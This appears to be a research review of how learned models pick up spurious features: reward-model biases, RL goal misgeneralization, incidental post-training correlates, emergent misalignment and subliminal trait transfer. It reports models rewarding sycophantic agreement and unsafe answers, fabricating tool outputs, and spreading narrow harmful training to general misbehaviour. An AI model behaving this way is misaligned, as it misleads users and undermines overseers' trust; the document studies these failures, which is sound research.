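In the example, each difference is +1 if the chosen answer is the better (or longer) one and −1 if it is not. The averages are μ_q = 0.4 and μ_ℓ = 0.2, and S_qℓ is 0.5. If the model measures quality perfectly, S_qq is 1 and the weight on length is exactly zero. If it measures quality with a random error of variance 1, S_qq rises to 2 and length should add 0.23 nats to the longer answer's score. If it cannot measure quality at all, length should add 0.41 nats, the log-odds of 60%.

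The same data can therefore justify a reliance of anywhere from 0 to 0.41 nats, depending on how well the model can detect quality, and anything above 0.41 is excess. The formula is a useful baseline because salience, in the sense of a feature's scale, doesn't affect how much influence it gives the feature. The same is true of a least-squares probe without a penalty.

Moya and colleagues prove that a spurious feature generally gets some weight if its average difference is not zero or if it correlates with quality. (The zero weight in the example is a special case in which the two effects cancel.) More data from the same source doesn't help, because both are properties of the source. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the same work, reports that on a test with the correlations reversed, neural networks' accuracy stayed at around 25% as the training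 set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. This result is not in itself evidence about salience, since the best-fitting weights can also fail when correlations reverse.

### Correlations in real preference data

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for such correlations in seven preference datasets without naming the features in advance. For each pair of answers, they took the difference between the two text embeddings (numerical summaries of the text). They trained a sparse autoencoder to break these differences down into 32 components, about four of which are active for any pair. They then had a language model describe each component in words, and used logistic regression to estimate how much each one changes an answer's chance of being preferred, holding the difference in length constant.

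| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (votes on a public chatbot comparison site) | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF (ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment (conversations about values) | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
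| Reddit | Slang or informal language | +7 |

*Dataset Featurization* (2025), which uses another method to recover features, also finds that clear, distinct sections predict a win in HH-RLHF.

Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely reason for the annotators to disfavour responses about sustainability, since three quarters of them describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues think sustainability wasn't relevant to the prompts. A reward model that learned to penalise it everywhere would be generalising badly from a real correlation, and this could happen even if the feature were not especially salient.

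The correlations also differ between datasets. Flippant jokes make an answer more likely to be preferred in Reddit and LMArena data but less likely in HH-RLHF, so which answers a reward model scores highly depends partly on where its data come from.

LMArena users often voted against answers that refused harmful requests. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained a reward model. Accuracy on a safety test, where guessing would give 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. The original model had apparently learned to prefer unsafe answers because they were correlated with users' votes in the training data.

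The recovered features describe only part of what a reward model can learn. They predicted people's choices with an average AUROC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model. They also describe the preference data, not the model, so they cannot show how much a model relies on each one.

### Changing one feature at a time

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured reliance by having a language model rewrite answers to be longer, vaguer, more structured, more flattering or more jargon-heavy. The model then rewrote each new answer to remove the added feature, so that both versions contained any side effects of rewriting. The paper compared the preferences of four reward models and three chatbot judges with the majority vote of three people on 100 pairs per feature.

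The models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Overall, they disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Reward models disagreed with the majority on more than 50% of pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15% for structure, which people also liked. Reward models preferred flattery about as often as people did (about 50% of the time), whereas the chatbots chose it 75 to 85% of the time.

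Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs from the training data for all four reward models. When only one answer was structured, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

The 89.5% counts only which version scored higher, however small the difference, so comparing it with 65.5% cannot show whether the models exaggerate the correlation. A model that added exactly 0.64 nats for structure, the amount a 65.5% win rate implies, would prefer the structured version every time if the answers were otherwise equal. The same problem affects jargon, where the data imply only 0.18 nats. To detect excess reliance, researchers need the size of the score difference as well as its sign.

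A reward model's preference is harder to attribute to the data when it runs opposite to people's preferences. In the rewritten pairs, having more of a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. For vagueness, length and flattery, the correlation with people's choices was about the same in the training sample as in the rewrites. This suggests that the models rely too much on at least some features, but rewriting may change more than the intended feature. For example, a vague answer often touches on more topics, and broader answers may be chosen more often.

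Adding training pairs whose rejected answer had the unwanted feature reduced the models' disagreement with people by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. It slightly increased disagreement for structure and flattery, which the models had not preferred too strongly before. *RewardExplainer* (2026) searches for such biases automatically and reports that training against them works better than adding the same amount of ordinary preference data. These searches find features that reward models use, so they cannot show how many fainter correlates the models ignored.

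### Newer models and opposite biases

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them recent. For primary-school maths problems, they compared a wrong answer with a correct one that was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). The oldest model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise but usually chose it when it was padded. Several newer models were less accurate when the correct answer was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, so this reversal is more consistent with models following correlations in their training data than with a fixed attraction to a salient feature.

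Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer reduced every reward model's accuracy, by an average of 22.6%. The preference labels in HH-RLHF disfavor uncertainty, so a correlation in the training data is a plausible cause here too, but most of these models were trained on other datasets.

Fein and colleagues also tested agreement with the user. They kept only questions that a reward model answered correctly without a suggested answer, then added one to the user's message.

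| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (the oldest) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

The three Skywork models are the most informative because they share a training pipeline but start from different language models. One accepts wrong suggestions almost twice as often as another. A correlation in the shared data cannot by itself explain that difference, so something about the starting model matters. It could be the salience of agreement, or how confidently each model identifies the right answer. That confidence is likely to be lower in the smallest model. Scoring both features in the starting models would help to decide between these explanations.

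The study also used a difference-of-means probe to find one direction for each bias in the last layer's activations, then deleted that direction to try to remove the bias. This reduced the biases for length, hedging and the position of an answer in a list. It failed for agreement, because removing agreement with wrong suggestions also removed agreement with correct ones. *BiasReducer* (2026) adjusts the final layer's weights separately for each new dataset, on the grounds that a feature's relevance varies between datasets. Whether deleting one direction removes a bias can be tested only on a trained model, so it cannot be used to measure salience before training.

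### The early work on length

Researchers first studied this problem mainly by looking at answer length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets and compared the scores of different answers to the same prompt. They then trained new models on data balanced so that, for each size of length difference, the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one.

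| Dataset | Longer answer preferred | Correlation of length and score | Correlation after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (long answers to questions) | 55.7% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack (technical questions) | 59.6% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD (artificial preferences) | 63.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The WebGPT data showed the weakest preference for length, but the model trained on it produced the scores that tracked length most closely. The model may rely on length too much, but the correlation can't establish this because it doesn't measure how many nats length adds. If a model has learned little else, its scores can follow length closely even when the effect of length is small, and the WebGPT model predicted only 61.5% of choices correctly.

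Balancing removed the correlation in two datasets, which suggests that a correlation in the data had caused it. In RLCD, a language model wrote the preferred and rejected answers from different instructions, so other properties correlated with length may have remained.

The models' mistakes on training pairs are better evidence that they rely too much on length. In the great majority of confident errors, the model gave the longer answer the higher score. Choosing the longer answer is right only 56 to 63% of the time, which does not justify such confidence unless large differences in length are much more reliable than small ones.

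### Measuring salience first

None of these studies scores the salience of competing features before training a reward model and then uses the scores to predict the model's choices. No 2026 study appears to do so either.

A suitable experiment would start with the language model that will become the reward model. Researchers would choose a range of features, including faint ones, and score each on pairs of answers in which the features vary independently. They could score a feature by the description length of "which answer has more of this feature" and by the activation difference between the two answers. Before training, they would publish which of the competing features they predict the reward model will rely on in each case.

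Experimenters would then build preference datasets in which two features, such as the correctness of a maths answer and a style feature, predict the choice equally well. If each feature is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, an ideal model gives each a weight of 2.2 nats and is undecided when they conflict. Consistently favouring one feature on the conflict pairs would therefore show excess reliance on it. Control runs in which only correctness predicts the choice would show whether the model can learn to use correctness at all. Reversing the style feature, so that its absence predicts a win, would separate the effect of salience from any existing bias towards the style.

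The test should also include pairs of equal quality. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, measure reliance with such ties, in which the two answers differ only in the unwanted feature. If m_n is the difference in score on tie n, their measure is

$$E=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N} m_n^2$$

The average squared difference is zero only if the feature never affects the score. Squaring hides the direction of the effect, so researchers would also need to report the average signed difference.

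Researchers would also test whether a style feature can be too low in salience for a reward model to learn at all. They would train reward models on plenty of data in which only that faint feature predicts people's choices, and check whether the models still ignore it.

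## What trained policies pick up

A policy learns from the results of its own actions, so its behaviour determines what data it gets, whereas a classifier or reward model learns from a fixed set of examples. An agent that always runs to the top right corner of a maze rarely finds out whether there is reward elsewhere. Reward can also arrive long after the actions that earned it, and training may then reinforce anything that reliably came before the reward. A correlate can be a cue in the prompt that indicates how to behave, or a goal in the world, such as an object or place that the policy learns to seek.

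Dependence on its own actions can make a policy slow to learn from counterexamples. Suppose a prompt allows two answers, and only one of them earns a reward of 1. If the policy gives that answer with probability p, its expected reward is p. With z as the log-odds of the rewarded answer, the average training signal is

$$\frac{dp}{dz}=p(1-p)$$

A classifier trained with cross-entropy on the same prompt gets a signal of 1 − p.

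| Probability of the right answer (p) | Signal for a classifier | Signal for a policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

When a shortcut makes the policy 99% confident in the wrong answer, a counterexample gives it a hundredth of the training signal it would give a classifier, because the policy almost never samples the right answer. Practical algorithms rescale their updates, but they cannot reward an answer that the policy never samples.

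### Extractability and reward

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues repeated Lovering and colleagues' test with a policy. The policy was a small version of GPT-2 that could already write film reviews without leaning towards praise. Each prompt was the start of a review, usually with a few added characters or words. The policy had to continue it with positive text if the intended feature was present and negative text if it was not. The team trained the policy with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, using a sentiment classifier to set the reward.

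Relative extractability, calculated from description lengths in the same model before this training, is above 1 when the intended feature is easier to extract than the shortcut. The last column below gives the share of training prompts that had to be counterexamples (prompts with the shortcut but not the intended feature) before the policy earned a high reward on such prompts.

| Intended feature | Shortcut | Relative extractability | Counterexamples needed |
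|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Starts with "-" | 0.19 | 50% |
| Rating of at least 6 out of 10 | The word "review" after the rating | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" rather than "movie" | Starts with "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| "$" (second if both symbols appear) | "#" | 1.33 | None |
| "$" (first if both symbols appear) | "#" | 1.58 | None |
| Starts with "-" | Even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | None |

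Without any counterexamples, the average reward on conflict prompts rose with relative extractability. The first and last pairs contain the same two features in opposite roles, and the policy favoured the dash in both. But the researchers designed these pairs so that the model could hardly extract the number of spaces, which makes them weak evidence about competition between two usable features. The other four pairs cover a much narrower range, from 0.57 to 1.58.

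The 50% figure is also doubtful. If half the training prompts are counterexamples, and the rest are split evenly between prompts with both features and prompts with neither, a policy that always writes negative text is right 75% of the time. In the space-counting task, reward on prompts with both features fell sharply when there were many counterexamples, and Cruz and colleagues suggest that the policy had learned to always write negative text. Such a policy would earn a high reward on counterexamples without learning to count spaces.

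Training never included prompts with only the intended feature. More counterexamples raised the reward on these prompts in the rating task, but not in most other tasks. One reason is that the training data still fit two rules: write positive text whenever the intended feature is present, or only when both features are present. Counterexamples rule out reliance on the shortcut alone but cannot distinguish between these two rules. When the intended feature was the initial dash, the policy did well on these prompts even without counterexamples.

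The team discarded runs in which the policy did not get a high reward on prompts with neither feature, reasoning that training had not converged. This filter removes a policy that always writes positive text but keeps one that always writes negative text.

The pattern also appeared in a task about toxic text and in a larger version of GPT-2, for which the team reused the smaller model's description lengths. They also trained a small transformer from scratch to continue a list of ten digits with rising or falling digits. When the intended feature was the presence of a 1 and the shortcut was the presence of a 2, the two were equally extractable, and the policy earned over 90% of the maximum reward with 10% counterexamples. In the supervised version, Lovering and colleagues had eliminated errors with only 0.1%. The networks and measures differ too much for a precise comparison, but the gap is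 consistent with policies getting a weaker signal from counterexamples.

### Four equally informative cues

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, varied the type of cue while holding predictivity constant. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes both images and text, to rate image quality, and rewarded it when its rating was close to the average human rating. They added a cue to each prompt, with one version for better images and another for worse ones, and the cue matched the image's quality about 90% of the time. In control runs, they shuffled the cues so that these no longer predicted image quality.

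They then switched the cue but kept the image the same. The table shows how much this changed the model's rating on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Cue | Before training | After training, cue informative | After training, cue shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter A or B | −0.01 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| A neutral sentence, repeated eight times or given once | −0.03 | 0.59 | −0.01 |
| A claim that the source is good or bad | 0.24 | 1.36 | 0.01 |
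| A preliminary rating of 4.5 or 1.5 | 0.82 | 1.37 | 0.01 |

As with length in reward models, a learner is justified in relying to some extent on an informative cue. But all four cues were about equally informative, so an ideal learner would rely on them equally. The large differences in reliance must come from how the model handles each cue.

The model's initial sensitivity only partly predicted its later reliance. The two cues that already influenced the ratings had the largest effects after training. The letters and the repeated sentence both had little influence at first, but after training the sentence had over five times the effect of the letters. Repeating a sentence eight times probably changes the activations much more than changing one letter, so measuring the activation difference might have predicted this gap. The controls also show that initial reliance can change, since training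 with shuffled preliminary ratings almost eliminated the model's sensitivity to them.

The policy came closest to ignoring the letters. Even so, the rank correlation between the model's ratings and human ratings fell from 0.84 when the letters followed the training pattern to 0.80 when they were reversed. With one trained model per condition, it is hard to tell how stable such a small effect is.

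Reliance on a learned cue can also depend on its wording. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen3 model on multiple-choice questions with correct labels and an annotation called "Reward" beside one of the options, then changed only the annotation's name. The model followed the annotation most often when its name was related to "reward", less often when it was the invented word "Florp", and least often when it was "Cost". The order varied between models and prompt templates, so a single salience score for the annotation would miss part of what determines its influence.

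Reinforcement learning can also strengthen simple features when nobody plants a cue. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracks internal features of language models while they learn to solve maths problems. The features that grew with the reward mostly responded to paragraph breaks, headings and the boundaries between reasoning steps. Training on one set of problems raised accuracy on another by 13 percentage points when answers had to be in the required format, but by only 3 points under more lenient marking. Most of what carried over was therefore the format, which is not a shortcut because it was part of the task.

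### Goals in games

In goal misgeneralization, an agent still acts competently in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) demonstrated this in CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level.

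An agent can hit the coin by accident, so a fair test needs a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59% of levels, while a program that moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 56%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that a few counterexamples, with the coin placed at random in just 2% of training levels, greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), researchers spread the coin over the rightmost fifth of the training levels, and the agent then found it anywhere. In a maze where the reward was cheese near the top right corner, however, agents kept using location until the cheese's position varied over quite a large area.

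Different parts of the same agent can also rely on different correlates. PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward to help train the actor. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates rose near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. The researchers then made the wall permeable. In all 114 episodes where the agent reached it, the actor kept going right and passed through, even though the critic gave the highest value to positions just before the wall. This is possibly because "press right" is a simple rule for choosing actions, while the wall is a simple sign that reward is near. If so, salience depends on what the learner has to output as well as on its input.

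The timing of rewards also matters. In another game, agents earned a reward for each chest they opened, and each chest used up one key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so almost every key led to a reward. When the researchers reversed the ratio, agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Some even tried to reach the pictures of keys in the on-screen inventory. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learn goals like collecting keys partly because they come up more often than the intended goal.

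Language models can show a similar attraction without any training in the game. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes how a goal-like object with no use systematically influenced agents in grid worlds. The suggested cause is an association learned in training, such as the one between keys and progress in games.

### Colour, shape and the random seed

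Langosco's team also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. This looks like evidence that colour is more salient than shape.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that the agents' choice was largely about something other than colour versus shape. They noticed that shrinking the images for the agent made the line invisible about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They then built a simpler maze without this problem and trained over 1,000 agents, in groups whose members differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training mazes.

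Most agents again preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem. The agents receive an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and green channels. An agent that relies on the red channel to find its goal can detect a yellow gem but not a green line, while one that relies on the green channel can detect both objects, and the line has the shape it was trained to reach.

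To test this explanation, the researchers made the background black and had the agents choose between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Their choice between the lines accounted for 56% of the variation in whether they preferred the yellow gem to a red line. Oddly, in a separate group of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving competently.

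The red and green channels were equally predictive, and probably similar in salience, so the random seed could determine which one an agent relied on. No salience measure can reliably predict that outcome. The experiment also shows that the features people name may not be the ones an agent uses. A salience score for "yellow" would have combined two features that lead to different behaviour.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 maze agents with goals such as a red cross or a blue ring, some with two goals in succession. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects and used all the agents' choices to fit a strength for each feature.

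| Feature used in training goals | Fitted strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

In the model, an agent's attraction to a goal is split among the goal's features roughly in proportion to their strengths. After training on a red cross, "cross" gets about two thirds of the attraction and "red" one third. After training on a red diamond, "red" gets about 56% and "diamond" 44%. The agents' choices matched this order, since the one trained on a red cross mostly chose crosses and the one trained on a red diamond mostly chose red objects. Black is probably weak because the maze's walls are also black.

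The strengths also help to predict the choices of agents left out of the fit. A model fitted only to agents with one training goal did much better than chance at predicting the choices of agents with two. But Brown and Young fitted the strengths to the behaviour of trained agents, and neither they nor Ramanauskas and Şimşek scored the features before training. Langosco's team likewise inferred from what agents learned that some goals were easier to learn. The game experiments are therefore consistent with salience driving the choice of goal, but they do not test a prediction made in advance.

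In Brown and Young's experiments, agents also remained attracted to features of their first goal after training on a second. If the two goals shared a feature, agents valued the second goal's new feature less than they otherwise would have, because the shared feature already led them to the reward. This resembles gradient starvation. A model that used only the last training goal fitted the data clearly worse, but ignoring only the order of the goals made little difference. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, so chance may explain some of the differences between individual agents.

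### Incidental correlations in post-training data

Developers turn a language model into an assistant by training it on many separate datasets, such as one for coding and another for refusing harmful requests. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can learn to choose a behaviour based on an accidental property of the dataset used to teach it. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13.

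They studied Tülu 3, a model whose developers published its training data, to trace such behaviour to its source. They had a language model list ten properties of every training prompt and ten of every answer. For a given failure, they picked the property of the answer most responsible for it, found the 1,000 closest matches among the training answers, and counted which properties the corresponding prompts shared.

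| Property of the prompt | Behaviour of Tülu 3 | Likely source in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Formal vocabulary | Writes code that nobody asked for | 85% of uses of "elucidate" came from one coding dataset |
| Asks who made another AI model | Names its own developer | 220 examples about its own identity |
| A maths problem in two parts | Ends with "I hope it is correct" | 93% of such problems had this ending |
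| Asks when someone invented something | Denies true facts | About 250 questions with false premises |

Some of these correlates are very rare. The 250 questions about inventions make up less than 0.03% of the data, but the right response to questions in that format was nearly always to reject the premise. When the researchers removed some of these questions or added similar ones with true premises, the model denied fewer true facts. This is causal evidence that the correlation produced the behaviour.

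Accidental correlates can also lower benchmark scores. In one of Tülu 3's maths datasets, 23% of the prompts contained LaTeX, a notation for formulas, compared with 0.07% in its other maths datasets. Many of that dataset's answers used a Python tool that the model cannot run. Adding LaTeX to new maths questions increased the model's attempts to use this tool by 50% and reduced its accuracy, because the model often made up the tool's output. Reinforcement learning on maths problems had not removed this behaviour.

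Later training sometimes strengthened and sometimes weakened such behaviours, and Murray and colleagues could not predict which would happen. They also tested three correlates on versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all trained on the same supervised data. All three models had learned the correlates. The smallest followed them most consistently, but there was no obvious trend with size.

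The team describes these patterns as salient to models but did not measure their salience. It also looked only for failures, as in the searches for biases in reward models. Even identifying the correlate can be hard. Haiku rejected a correct sum every time when asked "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but never when asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?". In Tülu 3, placing text before a question about an invention reduced the false denials, even when that text was other examples of denials. The model may therefore have learned to respond to a combination of properties, including the absence of earlier conversation.

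### Narrow and general solutions

Fine-tuning can also spread a behaviour much further than the training data require. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated topics. At least two solutions fit the data. The model can become harmful only when asked about medicine, or harmful in general. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues arguing that the general solution is easier to induce.

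"Easier" here describes a whole solution, meaning a set of changes to the model's weights. A solution is more efficient if it reaches a lower training loss for the same amount of change in the weights, and more stable if the loss rises less when the weights are slightly disturbed. Neither property measures the salience of a cue. A model can easily detect that a question is about medicine, so learning the general solution would not show that the topic has low salience. Every training prompt is about medicine, so restricting the harmful behaviour to that topic does not reduce the loss, but it may require extra changes to the weights.

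*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* describes a search for training schedules that avoid emergent misalignment. None of the 29 schedules tested produced better behaviour on other topics while keeping the training loss as low. This would be expected if the general solution were easier, but the search covered only one model and one type of data.

However, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* reports that the general solution has limits, because harmful behaviour spreads mainly to prompts that the model represents similarly to the training data. Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured the distance between the activations for each of 822 test prompts and the average activations for the training prompts. The greater this distance, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

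The team measured the distance before fine-tuning, so the measure is not circular. But the figure probably overstates how accurate the measure is for individual prompts, because it comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at whichever layer gave the best result. In three of the four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room for a harmful answer. The measure predicts where a behaviour will spread, which is a different question from which of two competing cues will control it.

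Other evidence suggests that the spread depends on the data. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* finds that misalignment appears more readily when the training and test prompts have a similar underlying structure. Li and colleagues found that presenting the same harmful content as code instead of advice roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers. The activation direction associated with misalignment was similar in models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice, with a cosine similarity of 0.77. The similarity was close to zero between models trained on bad medical advice and on insecure code.

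## How a low-salience feature comes to be used

A feature can have low salience in several senses. It may be hard for a person to notice, account for little of the variance, or take a lot of data to extract, and a feature with low salience in one sense can have high salience in another. Some well-known experiments therefore may not contradict the claim that low-salience features seldom drive generalization, even though the networks in them rely on a single pixel, on patterns that people cannot see, or on traces of another model's preferences in lists of numbers.

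### A single pixel

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, changed one pixel in every training image of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They chose one position and colour for each class and used them for every image in it. A ResNet-18 classified 94.0% of unmodified test images correctly when trained on the original photographs and 15.6% when trained on the altered ones, where guessing would give 10%. Five other architectures trained on the altered photographs scored between 11% and 22%.

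To check that the network had learned the pixel, the researchers took the pixel changes from one image and added them to another chosen at random, so that the pixel and the object usually indicated different classes. The network predicted the class indicated by the pixel 72% of the time.

One pixel makes up three of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, so it accounts for very little of the variance. It is a strong feature because it is consistent. Wu and colleagues searched for the pixel position and colour whose change across a class's images had the highest ratio of average to variance. They also tested weaker versions of the pixel. In these tests, higher accuracy means the network relied less on the pixel.

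| What stayed the same within each class | Accuracy on unmodified images |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original images) | 94.0% |
| The pixel's colour | 85.3% |
| The pixel's position | 46.2% |
| Both, chosen at random | 50.7% (average of ten runs) |
| Both, chosen by the search | 15.6% |

The chosen pixel has no noise within a class, so it is prominent by any measure that divides a feature's size by its noise. It is also easy to extract, since the networks reached very high training accuracy within a few epochs, much sooner than on the original photographs. Making the pixel less consistent reduced its influence. Cutout, which blanks out a random patch of each training image, raised accuracy to 61.7%, and combining it with random distortions raised accuracy to 79.7%.

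Whether a network relies on a feature also depends on the competing feature. In Dragutinović and colleagues' experiment, a network trained with SGD mostly followed a digit's shape rather than a bright pixel. Objects in photographs are harder to recognise than digits, which may be why the network relied on the pixel so readily here. The one-pixel shortcut is therefore not a low-salience feature for the network, even though people barely notice it and it contributes little to total variance.

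### Image features that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network give a wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of these alterations exploit real features of the data. If the label y is +1 or −1, a feature f is useful when it correlates with the label. It is also non-robust when a small change δ to the input, chosen to do the most harm, can reverse that correlation:

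$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,]>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Bigr]<0$$

To test whether such features are enough to learn from, they altered each training photograph slightly until a standard network assigned it to a different class, then labeled it with that class. A photograph that still looks like a dog might now be labeled "cat". They trained new networks on these images and tested them on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs.

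| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class determined by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

When the new class is random, visible features barely predict the label, so the network has to use the invisible ones. The last row is a stricter test because both kinds of feature predict the training labels. If every dog is labelled "cat", a network can learn that things that look like dogs are cats. An ordinary photograph is then a conflict case, and a network that used only visible features would get every one wrong. The 43.7% accuracy means that the network followed the invisible features in many of these cases, even though the visible ones fitted the training data.

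Ilyas and colleagues also describe a theoretical model that helps to explain how a feature can be both invisible and influential. Two classes have normally distributed inputs with averages of μ and −μ and a noise covariance of Σ. The best classifier scores an input x by

$$x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

which is the whitened version of a difference-of-means probe. Suppose that a visible feature contributes an average of 1 to the score, and an invisible one shifts the input by ±0.2, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. The classifier's weight on the invisible feature is 0.2/0.01 = 20, so that feature contributes an average of 4. Moving the input by only 0.4 along its direction changes the contribution from 4 to −4, which reverses the answer. The invisible feature is faint by its plain difference but prominent by its whitened difference.

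Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the relabelling experiments and again found that networks learned from the invisible features. But they also found that some adversarial examples do not use features of the data. They tested whether alterations that fooled one network also affected four others, trained in the same way from different random seeds. Many of the smallest alterations had almost no effect on the other networks, so they probably exploited quirks of a single network. Most of the larger ones did affect the others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* objects instead that Ilyas and colleagues tested usefulness only in supervised image classification.

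The experiment also selects for salient features, because Ilyas and colleagues found their alterations by following a standard network's responses, which favors features that networks already respond to strongly. They did not measure how much data a network needs to extract these features. The result is strong evidence against using human perception to measure salience, but it cannot show how often networks use features that are hard for them to extract.

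### Preferences passed on through numbers

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output has no apparent connection to the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the main experiment with several animals. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love wolves, for example, and then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer containing anything besides numbers and separators. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers without giving it the instruction, and asked it about its favourite animal.

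In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%, but it was at most 13.1% when Nief and colleagues removed the model's standard opening prompt at test time. They used LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. The effect depended on the size of these matrices and disappeared when they trained all the weights. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found the effect with full training in a much smaller model, so it is not purely a product of LoRA.

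The trait is invisible to a person reading the numbers, and it is also hard for the student to extract. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher its preference by adding a known vector to its activations, then trained the student to recover this vector from the number lists. When the student saw only the teacher's numbers, its estimate was still quite inaccurate after tens of thousands of lists. When it saw the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, a few hundred lists were enough for almost exact recovery. The difference arises because the randomness in the teacher's choice of numbers obscures the trait.

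But the trait has to be prominent inside the model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the teacher's instruction mostly acts by shifting the teacher's activations in one direction. Removing this direction while the teacher wrote its lists eliminated nearly all of the effect on the student. They then added the direction for each of 16 animals to the original model. The more often this produced a preference for the animal, the more strongly that preference tended to pass to a student (correlation 0.75). For four animals, the direction never produced the preference, and none of those preferences passed to a student.

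### Why a shared starting point helps

The direction that makes a model favour wolves also slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student model can learn to imitate those numbers by learning the same direction, which makes it favour wolves too. In a different model, the direction for wolves may affect numbers differently, so imitating the numbers need not produce the preference.

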